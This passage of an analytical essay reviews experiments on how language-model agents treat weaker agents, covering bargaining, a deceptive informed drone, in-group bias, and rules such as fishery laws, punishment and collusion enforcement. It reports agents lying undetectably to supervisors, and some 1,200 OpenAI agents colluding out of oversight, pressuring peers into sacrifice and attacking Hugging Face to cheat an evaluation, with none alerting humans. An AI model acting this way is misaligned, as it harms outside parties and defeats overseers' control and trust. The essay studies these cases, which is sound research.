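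If the buyer has a discount factor of 0.4 and the seller has one of 0.9, a buyer that makes the first offer gets only 16% of the surplus. If they swap discount factors, the buyer gets 94%.

The study's own benchmark gives the buyer about 13% in the weak position and 91% in the strong one, after accounting for what the buyer knows about demand and for either side going first. Buyers played by the models got 40% and 71%. All nine models produced a more even split than the benchmark, so the side better able to wait gave up much of its advantage.

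*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared people and language models as negotiators, also found that the models often ignored their leverage, while people adapted to how much they had. Taken alone, these experiments might suggest that agents with the advantage are fairly gentle.

### Knowing what the other side does not

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports a less reassuring bargaining experiment, in which a Supplier could see the most the Purchaser could pay. The Supplier took up to 56% of the gap between its own cost and that limit in one setting, and up to 68% in the other. If its cost were $40 and the limit $120, taking 56% would mean a price of about $85.

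That is well short of the $119 that a ruthless Supplier might have demanded. The Purchaser could still refuse, and the experimenters ran each condition only three times. Smaller advantages had no consistent effect. A vague hint that the Purchaser was in a hurry slightly lowered the Supplier's share in one setting and raised it in the other. In one setting, a Supplier that knew the Purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, but couldn't see the Purchaser's limit, rarely reached a deal.

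An agent with private information used it much more freely when nobody could check its claims. In another experiment, two drones searched a grid of cells worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone could see every value, and the other knew only what the first one told it. The researchers told both to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight runs, 72 of the informed drone's 128 reports about cells were false.

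The lies were quite precise. In one round, the best cell was worth 2 and the next best was worth 1, but the informed drone reported them as 0 and 2. Its partner went to the cell worth 1, leaving the informed drone to take the cell worth 2. The team scored 3 points, the same as if the drones had swapped cells. The lie therefore affected only which drone got more, and a supervisor who watched only the team's total would not have noticed it.

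### Why some advantages go unused

These results differ partly because some advantages are much easier to use than others. A king only has to name one number, and the informed drone only has to change one. An agent that loses less by waiting has to reason through a series of offers and refusals to work out how large a share its patience can get it. Liang and Xu gave the agents the discount factors but not the shares that follow from them.

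The weaker side's defences also differed. A peasant couldn't stop the king, and the uninformed drone couldn't check the map. In the bargaining experiments, either side could refuse a deal, so an agent that demanded nearly everything might well have ended up without one. In the supply-chain study, a failed negotiation left both sides with nothing.

In Anthropic's market, Opus set better prices because it judged better what an item would fetch, so it used its advantage without having to decide to. To give that advantage up, it would have had to notice that its opponent was struggling and deliberately accept worse terms, against the interests of the person it worked for. This helps explain why instructions mattered so little there, where telling an agent to be aggressive changed its manner, and so much in the supply-chain study, where a new discount factor changed what an agent gained by waiting.

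The near-even splits could still come from a norm of fairness that the models learned from people, but there are also signs of miscalculation. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended to have low demand, which can get them a better price. They did this least when they were impatient, although in theory that is when they should have done it most. A classifier also detected agents that appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning selfishly in private.

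Researchers could test the two explanations by telling agents exactly what share their position would allow them to demand. If the splits stayed near the middle, a fairness norm would be the better explanation. If the strong side then took 90%, it had taken less before because it didn't know it could demand more, and weaker agents would lose that protection as models became better at working out their position. Existing results don't show a clear trend. When flagship models from different companies bargained, patient buyers took 81%, closer to the theory than the 71% they took in the main experiment, but patient sellers took slightly less than they had in that experiment.

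### The Shepherd Test

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), by Djallel Bouneffouf, Matthew Riemer and Kush Varshney, proposes the best-known test of how an agent treats less intelligent ones. The Shepherd Test is based on how people treat animals. A shepherd feeds the flock and protects it from wolves, but also shears the sheep and sends some to slaughter. An AI would pass if it could look after less intelligent agents, manipulate them and use them for its own ends, while securing its own survival and weighing their well-being against its own interests. A test of this kind has to separate care from good management, and the Shepherd Test doesn't quite do so.

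An agent that looked after weaker agents and never used them for anything would fail the test. The test is presented mainly as a way to recognise an important and possibly dangerous level of intelligence, rather than to certify kindness. An agent must understand others well to be able to both nurture and exploit them, and people would want to know when an AI has reached that point.

Passing the test would be weak evidence of care in the sense used here, which has to continue when the other agent can't repay. Sheep repay their shepherd with wool, lambs and meat, so a shepherd with no feeling for them would still keep them fed and safe from wolves. GPT-4o's king behaved rather like this. It kept the pool healthy and encouraged the peasants to cooperate for 11 rounds, then took most of what was left. The test also requires moral weighing, which might distinguish this behavior from care, but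 only if it changed what the agent did, because a king can describe the peasants' losses accurately and still take the money.

A better test of care would be whether the help continues after the recipient stops being useful. A shepherd who keeps feeding an old ewe that gives no more wool or lambs can't be doing it for what she will produce. Experimenters could test artificial agents in the same way by telling the stronger agent partway through that a weaker one has finished its last useful task, then seeing how long the help continues.

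## Whether loyalty among agents protects the weakest of them

Agents that came to feel for one another would protect a weak agent only if their concern extended to it, and that concern might lead them to treat outsiders worse. In the same way, a shepherd who keeps feeding an old ewe evidently cares about her, but he may be feeding her on grass from a poorer neighbour's field. Some critics of empathy think it tends to miss the weak and to worsen the treatment of outsiders.

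### One child on a waiting list

In an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995, people listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list for help. She was fictional, but they didn't know this. Half the participants tried to imagine how she felt, and the other half tried to stay objective. Everyone could then move her up the list, ahead of children in greater need. About three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings did so, compared with one third of the others.

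In a companion experiment, some people favoured somebody because they felt for them, even though they knew, as everyone else did, that this was less fair.

The psychologist Paul Bloom uses the waiting-list experiment in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We tend to feel it for people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and it hardly increases when more people are suffering. Feeling for a victim can also make people eager to hurt whoever they blame. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare without sharing their feelings, and working out where help would do the most good.

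Not all of this applies to artificial agents. A program can easily add up the energy levels of 1,000 agents, whereas people find it hard to feel for 1,000 strangers at once. But a program coupled to a single partner's need, like Yoshida and Man's Possessor, would be even more partial than Batson's participants, because it would pass food to that partner however hungry a third agent was.

### Concern that reaches outsiders

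Defenders of empathy reply that people can widen a concern that starts out partial. Hume accepted in his *Treatise* that we feel more for those close to us, but he thought we correct for this when we judge people's characters, much as we allow for distance when we judge an object's size. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning widens concern, because people who have to justify themselves to others struggle to explain why only their own group's interests should count. Batson's later experiments offer some support, as they found that when people empathised with one member of a stigmatised group, such as a person with AIDS, their attitudes to the whole group could improve.

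Impartial rules also depend on concern for the people they cover. A charity ranks children by need only if somebody cares about children they have never met. Bloom can accept this, since he wants compassion to guide the reasoning, but it is still disputed whether shared feeling is a good source of that compassion.

For outsiders, how agents spread their concern can matter more than how strong it is. Suppose an agent gives weight $a$ to its group's gains and weight $b$ to outsiders' losses. It will support a plan that brings its group $G$ and takes $H$ from outsiders when

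$$aG > bH \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{H}{G} < \frac{a}{b}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the agent accepts up to 2 points of harm to outsiders for each point its group gains. If living together raises $a$ to 0.5 and $b$ doesn't change, the agent accepts up to 5 points, so outsiders are less safe even though the agent cares more about others than it did before.

### How 1,200 agents treated one another

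Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to talk to one another in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents' unauthorised attempt to cheat an evaluation harmed an outside company, Hugging Face.

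OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, so they were close to equal in ability. But some had a large budget left for further work, while others had nearly used theirs up. Many also believed they had already seen something that would get them disqualified.

The agents were excited to find each other, and within six days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In most cases, they shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own tasks. Some passed their notes to a successor as their runs were ending. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work.

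They also developed shared rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a plan, and each shared project had an "owner". When one owner stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. The owner thanked it on returning. Another agent announced a riskier plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, then went ahead because nobody had replied. With too little time to read a proposal, an agent gets little use from its right to object.

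### Who took the risks

The group could learn some things only if an agent risked ending its own run or ruining its own task. One agent with little budget left accepted a request to take such a risk, said it would report back, and never did. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew alarmed and told everyone not to repeat the attempt. Their warning protected later agents but came too late to help the one that had volunteered.

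A leading coordinator then organised recruitment, giving long-running agents the job of finding others with little budget left and persuading them to take risks. One recruit, KAM1196A, promised to take part but later tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, KAM1196A wrote "gut says don't throw away" about its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

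A large budget didn't always protect an agent from this pressure. One agent with a large budget left worried about giving up its chance, and others urged it to sacrifice itself at once. It eventually reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. In another case, the agent giving permission told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". This at least asked for the volunteer's consent, though the volunteer already believed its task could not be saved.

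Agents could decline to run risky experiments. Agent 49903 had proposed one kind, and several others near the end of their budgets quickly tried it. When its own turn came, 49903 decided that the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk to its task and dropped its plan.

The group was more protective of agents that still seemed to have good prospects. Agents warned newcomers against actions they thought would lead to disqualification, and one advised another not to try an untested technique because the other agent's chances were still intact. They gave the opposite advice to agents whose chances they thought were already gone.

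This triage rested on a mistake, though it looks sensible. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no check of the kind the agents feared, so agents that were told they had nothing to lose may have had as much to lose as any other. The recruiters seem to have believed what they said, but they had little reason to question it because they stood to gain from the experiments.

### Concern for the group and for its members

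The prospect of future dealings cannot easily explain all this generosity. GPT-4o's king took most of the pool in its last round, but some of the July agents kept giving even when they were about to finish. One noted that it would never see the results of its experiment but called running it "altruistic".

There is also plenty of evidence that the agents valued help because it was useful. Many had impossible tasks, so a general way to cheat would have served them all. The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could have more than one reason: 97 wanted to learn about the scoring, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. These figures concern only one decision, though, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

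The agents may also have been following their training. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some situations, and they may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. KAM1196A's early reasoning included "We should obey collective", which sounds more like deference than affection. *The Hermon Moment* warns against romanticising the sacrifices as altruism. It argues that the agents had created a collective order together and then treated its demands as reasons to act. It also argues that their written reasoning may not reveal what caused their behaviour.

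Much of the help was aimed at the group's projects. Some agents did help a particular peer with its task without gaining anything for their own, but this help was often easy to give. One agent with a large budget, for example, decided it had room for some exploratory work. The hardest test was a peer that the agents thought could no longer succeed, and in several cases they tried to get one last useful result out of it. A dozen or more agents offered technical help to one such volunteer, but the help was for the experiment that put its task at risk. Overall, the agents showed a strong disposition to help the collective and much weaker signs of care for its members.

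Summaries of the record may make the agents look kinder than they were. The record was too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. The investigators found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and worried that the summaries were too charitable.

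### How the group treated outsiders

Many agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time, more than 90% joined in. One said it joined because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

At least one agent refused, concluding that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Others limited what they did but didn't stop. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

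One outsider did benefit from the group's rules. An agent wanted to email the owner of some data to ask for access, and first asked the other agents to consent or veto. One of them vetoed the message as unwanted or manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. The veto worked because that agent cared what its peers thought, and the same loyalty had drawn agents into the attack. But the group had no general rule that someone must speak for outsiders, so their protection depended on one member choosing to object.

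### Whether models favour other models

A wider loyalty among AI systems could put people at a disadvantage even if no system attacked them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer items described by language models. Five models each chose between a person's description and a model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. On average, they chose the model's description more often than human judges did.

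*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Suppose two sellers offer the same lamp, one with an advertisement she wrote herself and the other with one by GPT-4. At these rates, she would make about 64 sales to 100 human buyers, but only 5 to 23 if those buyers sent agents instead. She would lose those sales even though the lamps are identical and even if none of the agents disliked people.

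This resembles discrimination, and the experiment deliberately copies studies in which employers receive identical job applications under different names. But the team's preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), says that it doesn't test whether models recognise who wrote a text. The team suggests a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes a model rate whatever the text describes more highly. Human readers also tended to prefer GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers, so the team allows that models may simply write better ones.

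Żatuchin, who is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, used the same results to test for something closer to loyalty. If models favoured their own kind, GPT-4 should favour GPT-4's text more than that text's general appeal to other models would predict. Across all three types of item, this advantage was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 10 points, but it could have missed one of 3 or less. The two models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed no sign of favouring each other.

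An older experiment by Tan and colleagues found that models clearly preferred their own text, by about 15 points. But each model had written background for a question partly from its existing beliefs, so it may have preferred its own text because the content matched those beliefs.

So the evidence points to a shared taste rather than loyalty, which would require models to recognise members of their group and give something up for them. Laurito's models gave up nothing. A shared taste also gives weak models little protection, because some models' descriptions appealed to every chooser much more than others' did. An agent that writes in a less popular style may therefore lose out to other agents and to some people.

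Models can pick up more explicit group feeling from human writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models with only initial training, and some of those trained further, wrote positively about "us" and negatively about other groups. Since only some of the further-trained models did so, the tendency is probably not fixed. But the study looked only at sentences, and a model that writes warmly about "us" may still treat an outsider fairly when it makes choices.

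### When solidarity shields the weak and when it spends them

Solidarity protects weak agents best when agents can give help without using it up. In July, an agent could pass on a warning to 1,000 others and still have it. The agent with the smallest budget could use the warning just as well as the one with the largest, and probably needed it more, since it didn't have the budget to repeat the mistake.

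The weak are in more danger when the group needs somebody to take a loss. Suppose a volunteer must give up its own chance of success to run a risky experiment. The experiment has one chance in ten of working, and would then raise the chance of success for each of 300 agents by 1 percentage point. On average, the group gains 0.3 successes. If it cares only about the total, it should accept any volunteer whose own chance of success is below 30%, starting with the agent whose chance is lowest. In a group of 3,000, the average gain would be 3 successes, so even an agent that was certain to succeed should volunteer. A larger group can therefore demand more of its members, although it also gives them more help.

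Choosing the volunteer by lot would increase the group's expected loss. Suppose the agents' chances of success average 40% and the weakest agent's is 5%. The group of 300 would then expect to lose 0.05 successes by using the weakest agent and 0.4 by drawing lots. The experiment gains only 0.3 successes, so it is worth running only if the loss falls on a weak agent. Recruiters that had to enter the draw themselves would have a good reason to check this first, and to check whether the supposedly hopeless agents really had nothing to lose.

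A group that cares about each member separately would not treat a member as expendable because its chance of success was low. The group might still accept a volunteer, but it would have to give the volunteer accurate information and let it change its mind. KAM1196A had neither accurate information nor a chance to change its mind. The foragers Boehm described acted together to make a strong member back down, while the recruits in July seem to have faced the recruiters alone.

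A group that treats all its members well may still be dangerous to outsiders. Its members can share what they know and accept losses that a lone agent would avoid, which makes the group better at taking from others. A weak outsider would be safer among selfish agents that don't trust one another than among loyal agents that ignore its losses.

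## Whether rules restrain agents that do not care

A selfish agent can harm a weak neighbour without allies, and appeals to the neighbour's welfare won't stop it. Rules might, because monitoring, punishment and shared government can make harming the weak unprofitable or impossible, whatever the strong feel about them. Experimenters have tried all three on language-model agents, but they have mostly asked whether the group as a whole did better.

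A rule can raise a group's total output and still let its weakest member fail. Suppose five agents fish a lake that can supply 50 tons a month, and a rule limits each of them to 10. Four need 8 tons to keep running, but the fifth has less efficient hardware and needs 12. Under this rule, the lake lasts for years and the agents catch far more in total than if they had emptied it in the first month, but the fifth agent shuts down. To learn whether a rule protects an agent that can't protect itself, an experimenter has to track how that agent fares as well as the total catch.

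### Keeping a shared lake alive

Many later experiments have copied the fishery that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built for the GovSim simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. Fishing continues for 12 months unless fewer than 5 tons remain, in which case it ends for good.

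Most models of the time did badly. Across the fishery and two similar games about pasture and pollution, GPT-4o had the best result of the 15 models, reaching the twelfth month in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus reached it in 47% and GPT-4 in only 7%. Many of the others lasted less than two months on average.

When the researchers stopped the more successful models from communicating, overuse of the resource rose by about a fifth. Agents mostly used their conversations to agree on a limit, which is a kind of rule, but nobody enforced it. Only about 1% of what they said involved excusing their own catch or punishing someone else's.

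The researchers also prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence included the exact sustainable amount, and models that had to choose a catch by themselves had picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the agents that amount.

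Asking "what if everyone did that?" also works best among equals. *Kant-Q* (2026) treats the fishery as a symmetric game, in which agents have the same choices and expect the same rewards from them. A king who can empty a pool alone learns little from imagining everyone doing so, because nobody else can.

In GovSim's one test with a selfish agent, a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had been fishing for three months. The share of runs that reached the twelfth month fell from 53% to 33%. An equality score, on which 100 means all agents caught the same amount, fell from 94 to 72, though this may be partly because the newcomer had less time to fish. In one run, the others persuaded it to take less. But it had no more power than they did and depended just as much on the fish lasting, so this doesn't show that persuasion would restrain a stronger agent.

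Newer models are much better at sustaining a resource when they have equal power. Ten of the 11 models in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* did so in every run of the equal game, but GPT-5, one of the ten, failed in every run with a king. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the fishery harder by requiring each agent to obtain 7 units of fish per round. An agent that fell short drew on its savings and dropped out permanently when they ran out. With plenty of fish and no laws, groups built on eight newer models had at least one active agent at the end in 72.5% of runs, but every agent lasted to the end in only 52.5%. In the other 20% of runs, the fishery survived but some agents starved. These runs would have counted as successes if only the state of the lake had been measured.

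Piatti and colleagues' agents had no such individual needs, so their experiment didn't test whether an agreed limit protected a needy agent. Later versions of the fishery often don't test this either. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a team the same model, to keep differences in capability from creating deference or exploitation. That is a sensible control, but it leaves no weaker agent to study. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adds written norms about sustainable catches and honest reporting, along with a list of banned agents. Those norms protect the fish and everyone who depends on them, but they don't entitle a struggling agent to a minimum catch.

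### Paying to punish

Conversation does less to restrain an agent that benefits when others do the work. People often punish such free-riders, even at some loss to themselves. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would do the same.

Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the members of the group, regardless of what each put in. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group whose members can do nothing about free-riders and one whose members can use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives another agent 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 away. Counting both allowances, each agent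 ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes.

If six agents contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the free-rider ends up with about 67 tokens and the others with 47 each. If each of the six then spends one token to punish the free-rider, it drops to about 49 and would have done better to contribute. But each of the six would still prefer to let the others pay for the punishment.

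| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The researchers found four patterns. Llama, GPT-4o and two other conventional models built up cooperation and kept it. The other models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Contributions by o1-mini fell until they collapsed. At low and medium settings, o3-mini contributed roughly the same middling amount whatever happened. At its high setting, o3-mini swung between cooperation and free-riding, as did o1-preview, though each of these two results comes from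 a single run.

More deliberation can lower contributions because a model that calculates its own payoff for a single round will find that free-riding earns it the most. In a full group of seven, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to that agent, so it does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. A model that doesn't do the calculation may follow the familiar idea that contributing helps everyone. In its stated reasons, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The game also gave agents new identifiers every round, so an agent that thought ahead could not expect to build a reputation. The instructions set no goal, so each model had to decide whose payoff to reason about.

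But deliberation doesn't always have this effect. As o3-mini reasoned more, it contributed more on average but earned less. At the high setting, its contributions would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. The agents averaged 37, less than if they had all contributed nothing. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the other 10 or so. The conventional models mostly used rewards, whereas people in an earlier version of the game punished more often than they rewarded.

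Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave all seven agents the same allowance and the same power to punish, so they didn't measure what punishment does for a weaker agent. It could easily leave that agent worse off. An agent that had only 5 tokens and gave them all would look like a free-rider to anyone who saw only the amounts, and each punishment would take 3 more tokens from it. If a richer agent took advantage of it, the poor agent could afford little punishment. It would have to rely on others to pay for punishing the richer agent, and those that didn't care about the poor agent would do so only if they also wanted to deter the richer one.

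### A written ban and an enforced one

An outside enforcer removes the need for volunteers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested one in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, choose how much of two products to sell. The firms can collude by taking one product each, so that neither faces much competition.

The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. The first had no rule. In the second, each firm's prompt included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program without a language model checked public sales figures for signs of collusion and applied the penalties published in a governance graph, which ranged from warnings and fines to suspension.

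Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than with no rule. Enforcement lowered average collusion for all six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies. The firms rarely avoided penalties altogether, as the enforcement program took action in 81 of its 90 runs.

This is good evidence that penalties can restrain agents with no concern for those they harm, since the firms only had to care about profit. But the program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion. A firm could have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds in this way.

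Collusion usually hurts customers, but in this market they existed only as a formula for demand. The main results cover how the firms divided the market and what they earned. The firms' combined profits fell by about 16% under enforcement, but the results don't show what any buyer gained, or whether the firm with the weaker model in a mixed pair fared better or worse. The fines could have hurt a struggling firm more. The lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit or $200, whichever was greater, so a firm that made $1,000 would lose $350, while one that made $250 would lose $200, or 80% of its profit.

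### Submitting to a ruler

Somebody must control any program that issues fines, and the simplest arrangement is to give one agent power over the others. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant fear of one another and would have good reason to submit to a ruler who could keep the peace. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at whether agents running on GPT-3.5 would come to submit to a ruler in the same way.

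Nine agents each start with some land and a little food, and must eat one unit of food a day. Each day, an agent can farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. An agent being robbed can concede or resist, and its chance of winning if it resists depends on both agents' strength. If it concedes, the robber becomes its permanent superior and is expected to protect it from others. If that superior later concedes to another agent, its subordinates come under that agent too.

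The agents' instructions described them as self-centred and free of ethical restraints, and no agent ever gave anything away. On average across 85 runs, robberies still fell from about 39% of actions at first to 4% after everyone had submitted to a single ruler, while the shares of farming and trade both rose by more than half. Agents that remembered only the last day's events took much longer to submit, if they did at all, which suggests that agents submitted because they remembered losing.

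The simulation's rules account for some of the calm. Subordinates could not refuse when a superior robbed them, so there was less fighting. The instructions also told agents that robbing a subordinate would not add to their fame. Victims resisted about 80% of robberies before the ruler emerged and roughly 25% afterwards. With nine agents acting once a day, there was still a robbery about every three days, and the published rates don't show how many of these the ruler committed.

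Submitting to a ruler changes who dominates a weak agent in this society and makes the domination harder to escape. At first, any of its eight neighbours might rob it, but it can fight any of them. It ends up under a ruler it can't refuse, replace or leave, which fails most of the six requirements for protecting agents of unequal power. It may well be better off even so. If robbers used to take 4 units of its food a month and the ruler takes 1, it keeps 3 more units a month, but only as long as the ruler doesn't demand more. Dai and colleagues didn't report how much food or land subordinates kept, so we can't tell from their results whether the weakest agents got even this limited protection.

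### Laws that agents write for themselves

Giving everyone a vote could avoid dependence on one ruler. In the main part of Rehm's experiment, agents in the fishery could propose laws as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or exile a member. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the fishery and showed the agents the law's immediate effects before they voted. Any law that won a majority then ran automatically every round.

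When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%. Because Rehm made several such comparisons, the improvement could still be due to chance. In the harshest version, the lake gradually shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents, so five could survive only by drawing on savings.

| Government when the lake could feed only four | Runs that finished with nobody starving | Average number of agents left, out of five |
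|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| One agent could pass laws alone | 15% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Majority vote, with a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% | 1.40 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury look equally successful in the middle column because it doesn't count exiled agents as having starved. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had exiled members, while 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. Extended reasoning helped groups by making agents more willing to propose exile and vote for it. Agents with a treasury had something to share, so they rarely proposed exile.

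The treasury is the most encouraging result in these experiments for protecting an agent that can't protect itself, but agents had to pass a law to distribute it. Once the lake had shrunk, the shortage was 7 units a round, so 100 units could have covered it for all 12 rounds if the agents had kept the lake as full as possible. Yet 29 of the 40 groups failed. A guaranteed minimum that software distributed without a vote might have saved more of them, but Rehm didn't test one.

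The vote gave some protection against exile. Under majority rule, laws that would immediately remove a named agent passed less than 2% of the time. To find out why, Rehm took a conservation law that agents had passed while its clause for removing a member was still dormant, and varied when the removal would happen and what the ballot showed. Agents approved the law 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. They understood the delayed version, since two thirds of those voting on it mentioned the removal in their reasons. This could be dangerous for weak agents, because the poorest agent may vote with the rest for a law that names nobody but exiles whoever has the least savings in the next shortage.

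When the lake could not feed everyone, adding one sentence that reminded agents of their duty to the community led them to approve their own removal 91% of the time. A sentence advising them to follow their own interests cut this to 2.5%. The recruiters among OpenAI's agents in July had made a similar appeal to duty. A vote does little to protect a weak agent if whoever writes the ballot can persuade it to approve its own removal.

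A note about procedure restrained voters more than a note about harm. Support for exiling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters read that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they read that the exiled agent would not survive. Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots with either note, so their stated concern had little effect on their votes. But both notes were only sentences in a prompt, and each ballot was a single decision. The firms in the simulated market also had a written rule, and it made little difference over many rounds in which breaking it was profitable. A weak agent would be safer if the software blocked an exile until someone had produced the evidence.
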